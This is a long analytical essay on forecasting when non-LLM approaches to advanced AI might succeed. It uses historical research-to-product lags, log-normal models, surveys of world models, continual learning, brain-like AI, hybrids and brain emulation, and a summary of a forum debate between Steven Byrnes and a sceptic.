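A shared obstacle lowers the chance that at least one programme succeeds only modestly when there are ten programmes, but greatly when there are a hundred. If there is an 80% chance that the obstacle stops everyone, the chance of success cannot exceed 20%, however many programmes there are. Counting research groups can therefore badly exaggerate the odds, especially when many are working on versions of one idea.

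The forecast also depends on the median lag. The next table keeps the log standard deviation at 0.8 and the initial chance of ever working at 10%, and assumes the programmes are independent. The medians come from the transformer (a single case), the six AI ideas, the example above, and the drug lags measured from the early growth of research on the drugs' targets.

| Median lag if the method works | Within 7 years of conception, if it works | In the next 7 years at age 4, if it works | The same, with a 10% initial chance of ever working | At least one of ten |
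|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 66% | 73% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 12 years | 25% | 41% | 3.8% | 32% |
| 17 years | 13% | 27% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 36 years | 2% | 7% | 0.7% | 6% |

Shortening the median lag from 17 years to 5 raises the chance for ten programmes from 23% to 38%. If the median stays at 17 years, raising the initial chance of ever working from 10% to 25% brings the chance for ten programmes to 49%, while lowering the initial chance to 5% brings it down to 12%. The failure rate can therefore matter as much to the forecast as the lag, but historians have put far more work into measuring the lags of successes than into counting failures.

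### Does the reference class decide the answer?

The main objection to all these methods is that the forecaster's choice of comparison largely determines the result. In the log-normal example, someone who thinks a new AI method resembles the transformer gets 38% for ten programmes, and someone who thinks it resembles a drug gets 6%. The arithmetic doesn't show which comparison is better. Davidson's results vary in the same way. With trials as years, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/1000 gives 1.5%. His reviewers suggested other reference classes that could have changed the estimate substantially, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

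A comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, says that a "first trial" of AGI is not a clear-cut event with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical attempts. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of success was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the decision to treat research as a series of trials, though he tested only a few such models.

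Davidson responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that rough reference classes are better than none, and that people can use the framework to show exactly where they disagree. A forecaster who says that a new paradigm is 30 years away has also made assumptions about how hard the problem is and how often such projects fail, but nobody else can examine them. Davidson published a tool that lets readers enter their own inputs and see the result.

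This is a good reason to show the calculation, but it doesn't make the answer accurate. Two people can state their assumptions clearly and still have no data that would settle which of them is right. The calculation can at least show them which assumptions hardly matter. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, starting the count in 1945 instead of 1956 changes Davidson's year-based estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.1%.

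## Which routes to advanced AI do not rest on LLMs, and how old are they?

Researchers are pursuing five main alternatives to LLMs: world models that learn from video, agents that never stop learning, algorithms modelled on the brain, hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, and simulations of whole brains. Forecasters need to know how old each method is and how far its developers have got to estimate from past lags when it will work. Three of the five are about five years old or about forty, depending on which publication counts as the origin of the idea.

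### World models

A world model predicts the state of the world that will follow from the present state and an imagined action. LeCun gave this definition in an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A machine with a good world model can use its predictions to test a plan before acting.

Predicting text is manageable because an LLM can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. LeCun explains in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) that if a camera pans across a room, a system trained to predict each pixel cannot predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average.

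His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the scene. One network, the encoder *E*, turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers. A second, the predictor *P*, uses that list and an action *a* to predict the list for a later moment. If *x* is the scene now and *y* is the scene later, training reduces

error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

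The encoder can leave out the position of every leaf on a tree, because nothing could have predicted it. But if *E* leaves out everything and gives the same list for every scene, the error is zero even though the system has learned nothing. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun calls preventing this "collapse" the main difficulty.

LeCun published the full design in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. June 2022 is a defensible conception date, but most of the design's parts are older. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the same approach succeeded with text. In 1993 he and colleagues at Bell Labs compared signatures by passing them through two copies of one network, an early form of joint embedding. In 1990 Schmidhuber described a network that learned to predict its environment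 and used the predictions to plan.

The best-documented demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories absent from its training data, it controlled an arm by predicting the results of many possible movements and comparing them with a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

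LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as all the text on the internet contains, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, and it still had far less physical skill than a child. More video alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that researchers close to LeCun published further results in May 2026 that supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle.

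LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. AMI lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its intended uses. In September its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. FutureSearch's median estimate for a first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

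A product for factories could succeed long before anyone builds advanced AI. 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, rejects the term AGI and says the company does not chase labels. LeCun thinks that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He expects the rest to take a while, since for 70 years AI has been harder than researchers thought. On that estimate, the lag from the 2022 paper to advanced AI will be more than nine years even if the work goes well.

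He also told Manyika that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. One is probably a hierarchy of models in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Part of the wait is therefore for new ideas, and only some of the ideas the finished system would need date from 2022.

JEPA and LLMs both use deep networks, backpropagation and GPUs, and both learn by predicting missing parts of unlabelled data. But JEPA would not rely on text as its main source of knowledge or produce answers word by word. It would also need much less training on expert examples, because it would choose its actions by searching through predicted outcomes.

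### Agents that keep learning

Developers usually train an LLM and then freeze its parameters before releasing it. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), wants agents that keep learning for as long as they run. He argues that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. He and Khurram Javed call this the "big world hypothesis". In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

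Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published the Alberta Plan in 2022. The first of its 12 steps is an agent that learns continually to make simple predictions from inputs its designers have chosen, and the eleventh is a complete agent called Oak. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave at the AI conference NeurIPS, describes how Oak would build up its own concepts. For example, a household robot might notice a feature of the world, such as a door being open. It would set itself the task of opening the door, learn how to do it, learn to predict what happens when it does, and then use "open the door" as a single action in longer plans. Each of Oak's parameters would also have its own learning rate, which the agent would adjust from experience.

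Ordinary deep learning is poorly suited to continual learning. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a single-layer network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps the network able to learn by resetting a few of the least useful neurons at each step.

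Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the same ideas make "catastrophic forgetting" totally curable. That is a different problem, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The 2024 experiment mainly measured whether a network could still learn the next task, so it is weak evidence about how well the network remembers earlier ones. No published system yet combines all the parts of Oak at a scale that competes with LLMs.

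In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events happen while using only 20 watts, about the power of a human brain (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

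That goal would probably require new hardware, or a design that uses only a small part of the network at a time. The memory on today's AI chips uses very roughly 30 trillionths of a joule to read one byte. Reading a trillion parameters once, at one byte each, would use about 30 joules. A chip running on 20 watts would take a second and a half to draw that much energy, before it had calculated anything. Nichols (2026) writes in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab hopes to create the 20-watt agent "one day".

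Sutton does give odds for advanced AI in general, built by anyone using any method. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he sees a one-in-four chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2040, based largely on cheaper computing. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* reports that he gave the same odds for 2030 when he presented the plan. Undated slides on the Future of Life Institute's website give both figures, along with a 10% chance that it never happens. The slides place the first computers 70 years in the past, so they probably date from about 2015.

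Sutton's odds have therefore stayed the same for about ten years, even though 2030 is now closer. If the original 25% had been spread evenly over the 15 years from 2015, ten years without success would have left a 10% chance for the remaining five years. Either Sutton has become more optimistic about the pace of research, or he is repeating a round number that he never meant to be precise.

The Alberta Plan is four years old, but its main ideas are much older. In 1990, Sutton proposed Dyna, an agent that learns a model of its world and plans with it. His 1984 doctoral thesis addressed how an agent can work out which of its past actions earned a reward, a problem that temporal-difference learning also addresses. Like LLMs, the plan uses neural networks, and LLM developers already use reinforcement learning. But the plan would have to replace fixed training data, the separate training stage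 and probably the standard form of backpropagation.

### Algorithms modelled on the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has described in detail how a brain-like AI might work, though he is not trying to build one. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, has almost no knowledge at birth and acquires it through general-purpose algorithms. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger and pain, which reward some outcomes and punish others. Programmers who knew how the learning system worked could run a version of it on a computer with drives they chose.

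Nobody has published the brain's learning algorithms in a form that produces human-level ability, so the lag between research and working technology may not have started yet. The hope of finding these algorithms goes back at least to 1978, when the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, made that idea the basis of an AI programme in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* and founded a company, Numenta, the next year.

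The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta and has support from the Gates Foundation, has produced one of the clearest demonstrations of this approach. Its program Monty, released in 2024, learns to recognise objects by moving a sensor over their surfaces, much as a person can recognise a cup by touch. Monty is far from the general learner that Byrnes describes, and it is based on only one guess about how the cortex works.

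A brain-like system could run on existing chips and would also learn from rewards. It would replace the main training algorithm and the reliance on human writing, a larger change than LeCun proposes. Byrnes studies how to make such systems safe, so he has no product schedule that would show how much time he thinks is left.

### Neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Neural networks recognise patterns well but can make mistakes in strict logic, while symbolic programs follow exact rules that someone has to supply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, has long argued for combining the two. His essay *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes a hybrid that also has a large store of knowledge and keeps a model of the situation it is reasoning about.

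The essay's publication is a reasonable conception date for Marcus's full proposal, though he had already argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that minds need to manipulate symbols. Working hybrids existed by 1990, when Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier turned written rules into a neural network and then trained it on examples to correct the rules.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, shows what a hybrid can add. A symbolic program derives everything it can from the premises of a geometry problem. If that does not solve the problem, a small language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the symbolic program runs again. The combination solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The symbolic program alone solved 14, and GPT-4 alone solved none.

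Geometry suits the method unusually well because it has exact rules, so DeepMind could generate 100 million artificial examples and know that every one was correct. AlphaGeometry's success does not refute Sutton and Javed, who call synthetic data "a big mistake", because their argument concerns a world too complicated to simulate. Marcus's proposal, however, has to work in everyday situations, where Cyc's developers spent decades writing down rules and still left gaps.

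Hybrids are the furthest along of the five routes if any combination counts. Chatbots have been able to write and run programs since 2023, and Marcus has cited this use of symbolic tools as support for his view. His fuller design, with explicit knowledge at its centre, has not been demonstrated on as wide a range of tasks. Hybrids also have no single company to value, since much of the money comes from LLM developers improving their own products. Marcus has been more specific about when advanced AI will not arrive than about when it will. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that nobody would have AGI by the end of 2029.

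### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain without anyone having to understand how it thinks. Researchers would slice a preserved brain, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, trace every neuron and connection, and simulate the result. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out these steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Twenty years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had described transferring a human mind to a computer in his book *Mind Children*.

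The first wiring map of a whole nervous system, covering the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire group published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million connections.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The number of neurons mapped grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm and fly maps, doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of the human brain would arrive in about 2107. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and mapping has sped up greatly, but the calculation shows how much remains to be done.

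An emulation also needs more than a map of which neurons connect. The map gives only indirect evidence of how strongly neurons affect one another or how their connections change with learning. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. The worm's map was published 40 years ago, but nobody has yet emulated the worm's full behaviour.

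Public research agencies pay for most of this work because maps help neuroscientists whether or not anyone emulates a brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million to mapping larger brains. Sandberg modelled the remaining steps in 2014 and put the median date for a human emulation at around 2060, assuming one ever arrives.

Brain emulation would need computer chips, as LLMs do, and researchers already use deep learning to trace neurons through brain images. Nearly everything else would differ from LLMs, including the training, since an emulation would start with what the original brain had learned.

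### Four years old or forty

The table compares the dates. None of the programmes has demonstrated advanced AI, so the stages describe how far each narrower technology has progressed.

| Programme | Recent date (age) | Earlier date (age) | Stage in December 2026 | Forecast by a leading advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA world models | 2022 (4) | 1990 (36) | First demonstration, with robot arms | At best "a good path" by 2031 |
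| Continual learning agents | 2022 (4) | 1984 (42) | First demonstration of some parts | 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, by any method |
| Brain-like algorithms | 2004 (22) | 1978 (48) | Key algorithm still unknown | None from a builder |
| Neural-symbolic hybrids | 2020 (6) | 1990 (36) | Widespread as LLMs with tools; full design not yet demonstrated | No AGI by the end of 2029, by any method |
| Whole-brain emulation | 2008 (18) | 1988 (38) | Maps and simplified simulations of small brains | Median around 2060, if ever |

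The choice of start date matters because a programme's odds of success depend on its age. Sutton's programme could be four years old or 42, and in the earlier log-normal example the chance of success within seven years was 2.6% at the first age and 0.4% at the second. The recent date suits a comparison with the transformer, which took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and the 1984 date suits a comparison with backpropagation, which took 52. Measuring Sutton's ideas from 1984 but the transformer from 2017 applies a different rule to each.

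Sutton's early work has already led to useful products, but his complete agent has had only a few years of development, so the earlier dates also do not represent 40 years of steady effort on one system. LeCun makes a similar distinction in his conversation with Manyika. He says a new idea can take 5, 10, 20 or 30 years to become an industry, as deep learning did. But nearly every mobile speech system was using deep learning within 18 months of researchers showing that it improved speech recognition.

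### When LLM developers adopt the idea

Silicon Valley companies do more varied research than LeCun suggested when he told the audience in Paris that they all follow the same LLM approach and are afraid to leave it. 商傳媒 reports that Google DeepMind is working on world models in its Genie project and that OpenAI is studying video generators that may learn physics during training. According to Fortune (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but not through systems built exactly like today's.

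The term "world model" has several meanings, which makes it harder to tell which ideas these companies have adopted. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Her company, World Labs, which announced an agreement in September 2026 to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026), offers a system called Marble that generates scenes for people to explore. *From language models to world models*, by France's data protection regulator, CNIL, separates systems that represent the world from those, like LeCun's, that also predict its possible futures. If Marble counts as a world model, world models have already reached first practical use, but AMI has yet to release a product.

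Companies other than Sutton's are pursuing continual learning. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million for systems that learn while in use and need less computing power, according to *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026).

Developers can add some of these ideas to LLMs one part at a time. LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers this a primitive form of the search he wants. The lag for such a part may be closer to GRPO's 11 months than to the time needed to build a rival system from scratch.

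One way to classify a mixed system is to remove the language model and see what still works. AlphaGeometry's symbolic program still solves 14 of 30 problems on its own, so the system is hard to label as either dependent on its language model or independent of it. Most cases will be harder to judge, because companies seldom publish such tests and the parts may have been trained together.

How a programme is classified can determine whether it appears to have succeeded. If OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that permanently updated its parameters from each day's work, Sutton's central idea could reach hundreds of millions of people while Oak Lab had nothing to sell. The lag between research and working technology would end with that release for a historian tracing the idea, but continue for one tracing the company.

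## Could a new approach go from obscure papers to advanced AI in seven years?

In October 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. The author thought that LLMs would never reach AGI, and that whatever replaced them would almost certainly need more than seven years to go from conception to a working system. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, also expected LLMs to fall short of AGI, but he thought the author was far too confident about the seven years. The two argued about it at length in the comments.

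The author picked seven years because many people on the forum expected AGI within two to seven years. The post also set a high standard for AGI. A system would have to be as reliable and original as a person, adapt as well to unfamiliar situations and learn from as few examples.

### From 2018 to 2025

Byrnes imagined someone in 2018 making a prediction about an approach to AI that existed in only one or two little-known papers. Within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. AI, which could not pass an eighth-grade science test in 2018, would be solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes argued that almost everyone would have called this absurd, but it happened. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would take seven years or less to go from obscure papers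 to advanced AI, and thought it might go faster than LLMs did because today's chips and software are better.

The author replied that LLMs were still not AGI after those seven years. Most people who thought LLMs would become AGI expected it to take another two to seven years, which would make the full lag 9 to 14 years. If LLMs never become AGI, there is no such lag to measure.

This is correct as a point about lags. Neither of them thought that LLMs had reached AGI by 2025, so by their own standards the LLM case had run for seven years without producing AGI, which counts against a lag that short. Byrnes was using the case to show how far a field can move in seven years, and how badly a sensible observer would have predicted it. The case is good evidence against extreme confidence but weaker evidence for even odds, because he chose the most successful approach in the history of AI after seeing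 how well it had done.

The author offered some slower precedents. Deep learning took 41 years to get from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, which the author dated to 2011, although it won the ImageNet contest in 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 73 years after the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. The author conceded that nobody knows which of these comparisons, if any, is right.

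### How unlikely is "extremely unlikely"?

Part of the disagreement was over what the post meant by "extremely unlikely". The post used the phrase for AGI arriving by 2032 by any route, which it put at well under 0.1%. It also used the phrase for a new approach taking seven years or less, but the author declined to give a figure for that. Byrnes took it to mean less than 0.1% and said he would not have bothered to reply to "less than 20%".

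The log-normal model from the earlier forecasts can show what each number implies about typical lags. If the log standard deviation is again 0.8, and an approach that works has a chance *p* of doing so within seven years, its median lag is

median = 7 × e^(−0.8*z*)

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it.

| Chance of success within seven years, if the approach works | Median lag this implies |
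|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years |
| 20% | 14 years |
| 10% | 20 years |
| 1% | 45 years |
| 0.1% | 83 years |

Treating the 78-year average from Davidson's list of ambitious achievements as a median gives about a 0.1% chance of going from obscure papers to advanced AI in seven years. That is much too low if the right comparison is the six AI ideas, with a median of 12 years, or first-in-class drugs, with a median of 22. But AGI is far more ambitious than a cheque reader or a leukaemia drug. Although 78 years is probably too long for a first working system, a forecaster can defend a figure well below 10% by choosing harder precedents.

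### The first obscure paper and the last

Byrnes agreed that an approach takes much longer than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superhuman AI. He disputed how long it takes from the *last* obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough to attract wide attention. He pointed out that many researchers have worked on little-known approaches for years or even decades, so one of them could already be well advanced.

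The 41 years and the seven years are not rival estimates, because they start from different points. The years from 1970 to AlexNet cover the time before most researchers took deep learning seriously. The years from 2018 to 2025 came when deep learning was already famous and one branch of it was taking off. The full wait from conception, 1970 to 2025, is 55 years.

The original post counted from when an approach is first conceived, so Byrnes was partly answering a different claim. The post's author replied that nobody can know whether anyone has already conceived the right approach, or how long ago. This is a fair point, but it makes a confident "no" as hard to justify as a confident "yes".

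The last obscure paper is also hard to use as the starting point for a forecast, because people can identify it only in hindsight. Someone reading a new paper on world models in 2026 cannot tell whether a few more obscure papers will follow it or thousands.

None of the lag studies measures from the point when an approach stops being obscure, though a few come close. In the study of 102 drugs, approval came a median of 36 years after papers on the target began to multiply, and roughly 11 years after the "established" point. An approach stops being obscure between those two points, so the comparable wait for drugs is roughly 11 to 36 years, including human trials.

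The fission bomb and fusion power also illustrate how much this wait can vary. Both attracted wide attention early, but the bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, while fusion power is still unfinished after more than 70 years. In AI, expert systems became famous but never led to general ability.

### What the founders' own forecasts are worth

The author thought the timelines that founders of rival approaches give for their own plans were a better guide than the history of LLMs. In 2024, LeCun said his approach would take at least a decade and probably much more, or at least 12 years from his 2022 paper. Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, eight years after the Alberta Plan, though he may not have meant that AGI would exist by then. The author expected the true waits to be longer, because founders need a lot of confidence in their ideas.

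Both men have warned people not to rely on such dates. LeCun has advised people to be sceptical of anyone, himself included, who promises AGI within ten years. Sutton said researchers should aim for 2030 while knowing they will probably miss it. The post also listed failed predictions from elsewhere in AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists within about five years.

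Byrnes replied, correctly, that Sutton's forecast does not fit the claim that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. A 25% chance is 250 times as high as 0.1%, and dividing it by ten to allow for optimism still leaves 2.5%. LeCun's forecast is better evidence for the author, because it puts success outside the seven years even on a hopeful view. But these are only two forecasts, for different plans, and neither includes an estimate of how long the last stage would take.

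Byrnes also compared the record of failed predictions with the history of flight. In 1900, every past prediction that people would soon fly in a heavier-than-air machine had been wrong, but the Wright brothers flew three years later. The example shows that repeated failures don't rule out success, but it gives little reason to expect success soon, because a sceptic who doubted every such prediction before 1900 was right each time.

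### Two years from unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes had made a much stronger claim earlier in 2025, in an essay called "Foom and Doom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability). He guessed that a brain-like method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. Once it started to do impressive things that LLMs could not, he thought researchers would need at most about 30 more person-years of work to make it superhuman. He expected this to take between zero and two years, and thought a single training run might be enough.

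His main argument is that the human brain shows that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm is possible. The design of the whole body fits in about 25,000 genes, and the same basic brain that evolved for life on the savannah invented farming, science and rockets. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. It would look useless for a long time, but the process that brought it to human level would then take it further with little extra work.

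Byrnes also guessed that a single gaming GPU could train such a system. He challenged anyone who expects a slower transition to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work but keep it below superhuman level despite hundreds of person-years of effort.

In the most detailed reply, a critic suggested that computing efficiency would be the bottleneck. An early version of the method might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Meanwhile, researchers would run the inefficient version on huge clusters of chips, perhaps combined with an LLM. The critic expected such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. The critic thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs,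 yet they took many years of work.

Progress in games provides some numbers. The critic estimated that for AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, ten times as much computing improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human ability. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. By the critic's estimate, closing that gap takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. But the critic expected smaller gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, when AI systems in general reach the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same climb would take

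10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computing.

How long a factor of 38,000 would delay progress depends on how much computing the method needs at first. If it first works on one gaming GPU, a company with a large data centre could supply the extra computing almost immediately. If it already fills a data centre, the company would need better algorithms or many more chips. Another commenter doubted that one GPU would be enough, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming GPU. Byrnes's estimate depends on his theory of what the brain computes, and nobody can test it without the algorithm.

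Critics also questioned whether the method would stay unimpressive until it was nearly finished. They argued that evolution built the brain through many small changes, each of which had to be useful on its own, so an incomplete copy should be useful too. A defender of Byrnes replied that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

The history of LLMs offers mixed evidence on whether improvements have to accumulate slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an estimated 22,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested at small scale accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Together these make up less than a 100-fold gain, leaving a factor of at least 220 to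 explain. They trace most of the total gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used.

This supports Byrnes's view that one idea can matter more than many refinements. But it also suggests that a good idea may need a large computer to show its full value, which is hard to reconcile with progress on a single gaming GPU.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which begins with three estimates that the computing needed for a given level of LLM performance halves every six to eight months. He thinks the usual picture of this progress as many small improvements is somewhat misleading. Where the picture is accurate, he thinks the reason is that LLMs depend on huge amounts of data and computing, and he does not expect a brain-like method to do so.

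The critic expected the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Most of that range is also below seven years. The critic disagreed much more about how much warning people would get, because he or she expected weaker versions to be in use first.

### What the results of late 2026 changed

Some of the facts used in these arguments are now out of date. The 2025 post said that nobody had gotten a new scientific discovery out of an LLM. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported.

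Two months later, on 20 November, a mathematician named Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described how Claude tried to prove it and failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Alpöge guided the search for the proof and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The day after the announcement, two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the result.

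Byrnes had expected LLMs to remain research tools comparable to search engines and programming software, but a model that supplies a crucial step in such a proof is already doing more than that. He had also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might stay open for a long time and still have an elegant solution, as he thinks intelligence does. The released proof, at about 17 million lines of code, does not look elegant, but code for a proof checker has to spell out every step, and the central idea may be much shorter.

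Two other premises of the post have weakened. The author did not expect rapid progress on tasks that an AI carries out alone over many steps, but METR has since measured it. The author also thought that unusual approaches could rarely get money, but LeCun's company has since raised more than $1 billion. Less famous researchers may still struggle to raise money.

These results do not settle whether LLMs will reach AGI. The post argued that tests of LLMs favour tasks that software can grade, and writing a proof that Lean can check is that kind of task. Proving a theorem also does not show that a system learns from as few examples as a person does.

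The most direct effect on non-LLM routes is that LLMs are less likely to need replacing. Byrnes and the author both discussed what would happen if LLMs fell short, which is now harder to assume. If LLMs do fall short, today's models could still help researchers find and develop the next approach, which makes a seven-year lag more plausible than it was in 2025.

Better LLMs also make it harder for another approach to get noticed. A new kind of AI could once have attracted attention by writing a coherent page of text. Now it has to do something valuable that a model capable of helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot. It may therefore stay obscure until it is much closer to advanced AI. That would shorten the time between the last obscure paper and advanced AI, even if the time from the first paper stayed the same.

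Astral Codex Ten expects this last stage to be very short. The essay argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on something else as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stalled, it argues, the companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already knew about, and progress would continue from there. That could happen if one of the alternatives needed only more computing power, but one that needed as much further work as LSTM did would not be ready in a few months.

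## Which causes of past lags still apply to AI?

Many past delays had little to do with the quality of the idea. Convolutional networks needed faster chips, work on SARS vaccines stopped when demand disappeared, and gas power in Britain waited for a change in European rules. If such obstacles are gone, a new AI method could go from research to use much faster than the historical record suggests. Several of these obstacles have shrunk a lot, but mainly for methods that run well on the chips AI companies already own.

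### Is the scaling-up already done?

The argument that companies could switch to a new method within months assumes that they can reuse their chips, data centres and software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company uses its own AI, gives some evidence about the chips. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the GPU capacity researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the capacity they used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies the total fell by only about 2%.

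Companies can therefore move chips between projects within days. But the chips went to other OpenAI models, for which the company presumably had working training software. A new method would start with less of this software. In the 2025 forum debate, Byrnes pointed out that much of the software for large training runs is general, such as programs that divide a calculation among many chips and save its progress. Scientists already use JAX, a machine learning library, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Another commenter replied that engineers have tuned much of the rest for today's models, so a different method would run into new bottlenecks.

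Even a familiar design needs a lot of testing before a large training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that these tests now use as much computing power as training a whole model took 18 months earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. A method that nobody has tried at scale would probably need more testing. Altman also said that computing power is still the company's main bottleneck, so a new method would have to take chips away from LLMs.

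The claim is therefore about half right. Companies would not have to spend years raising money and building data centres again. But some of the years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into learning how to train large models, and researchers might have to learn different lessons for a new method.

### The hardware lottery

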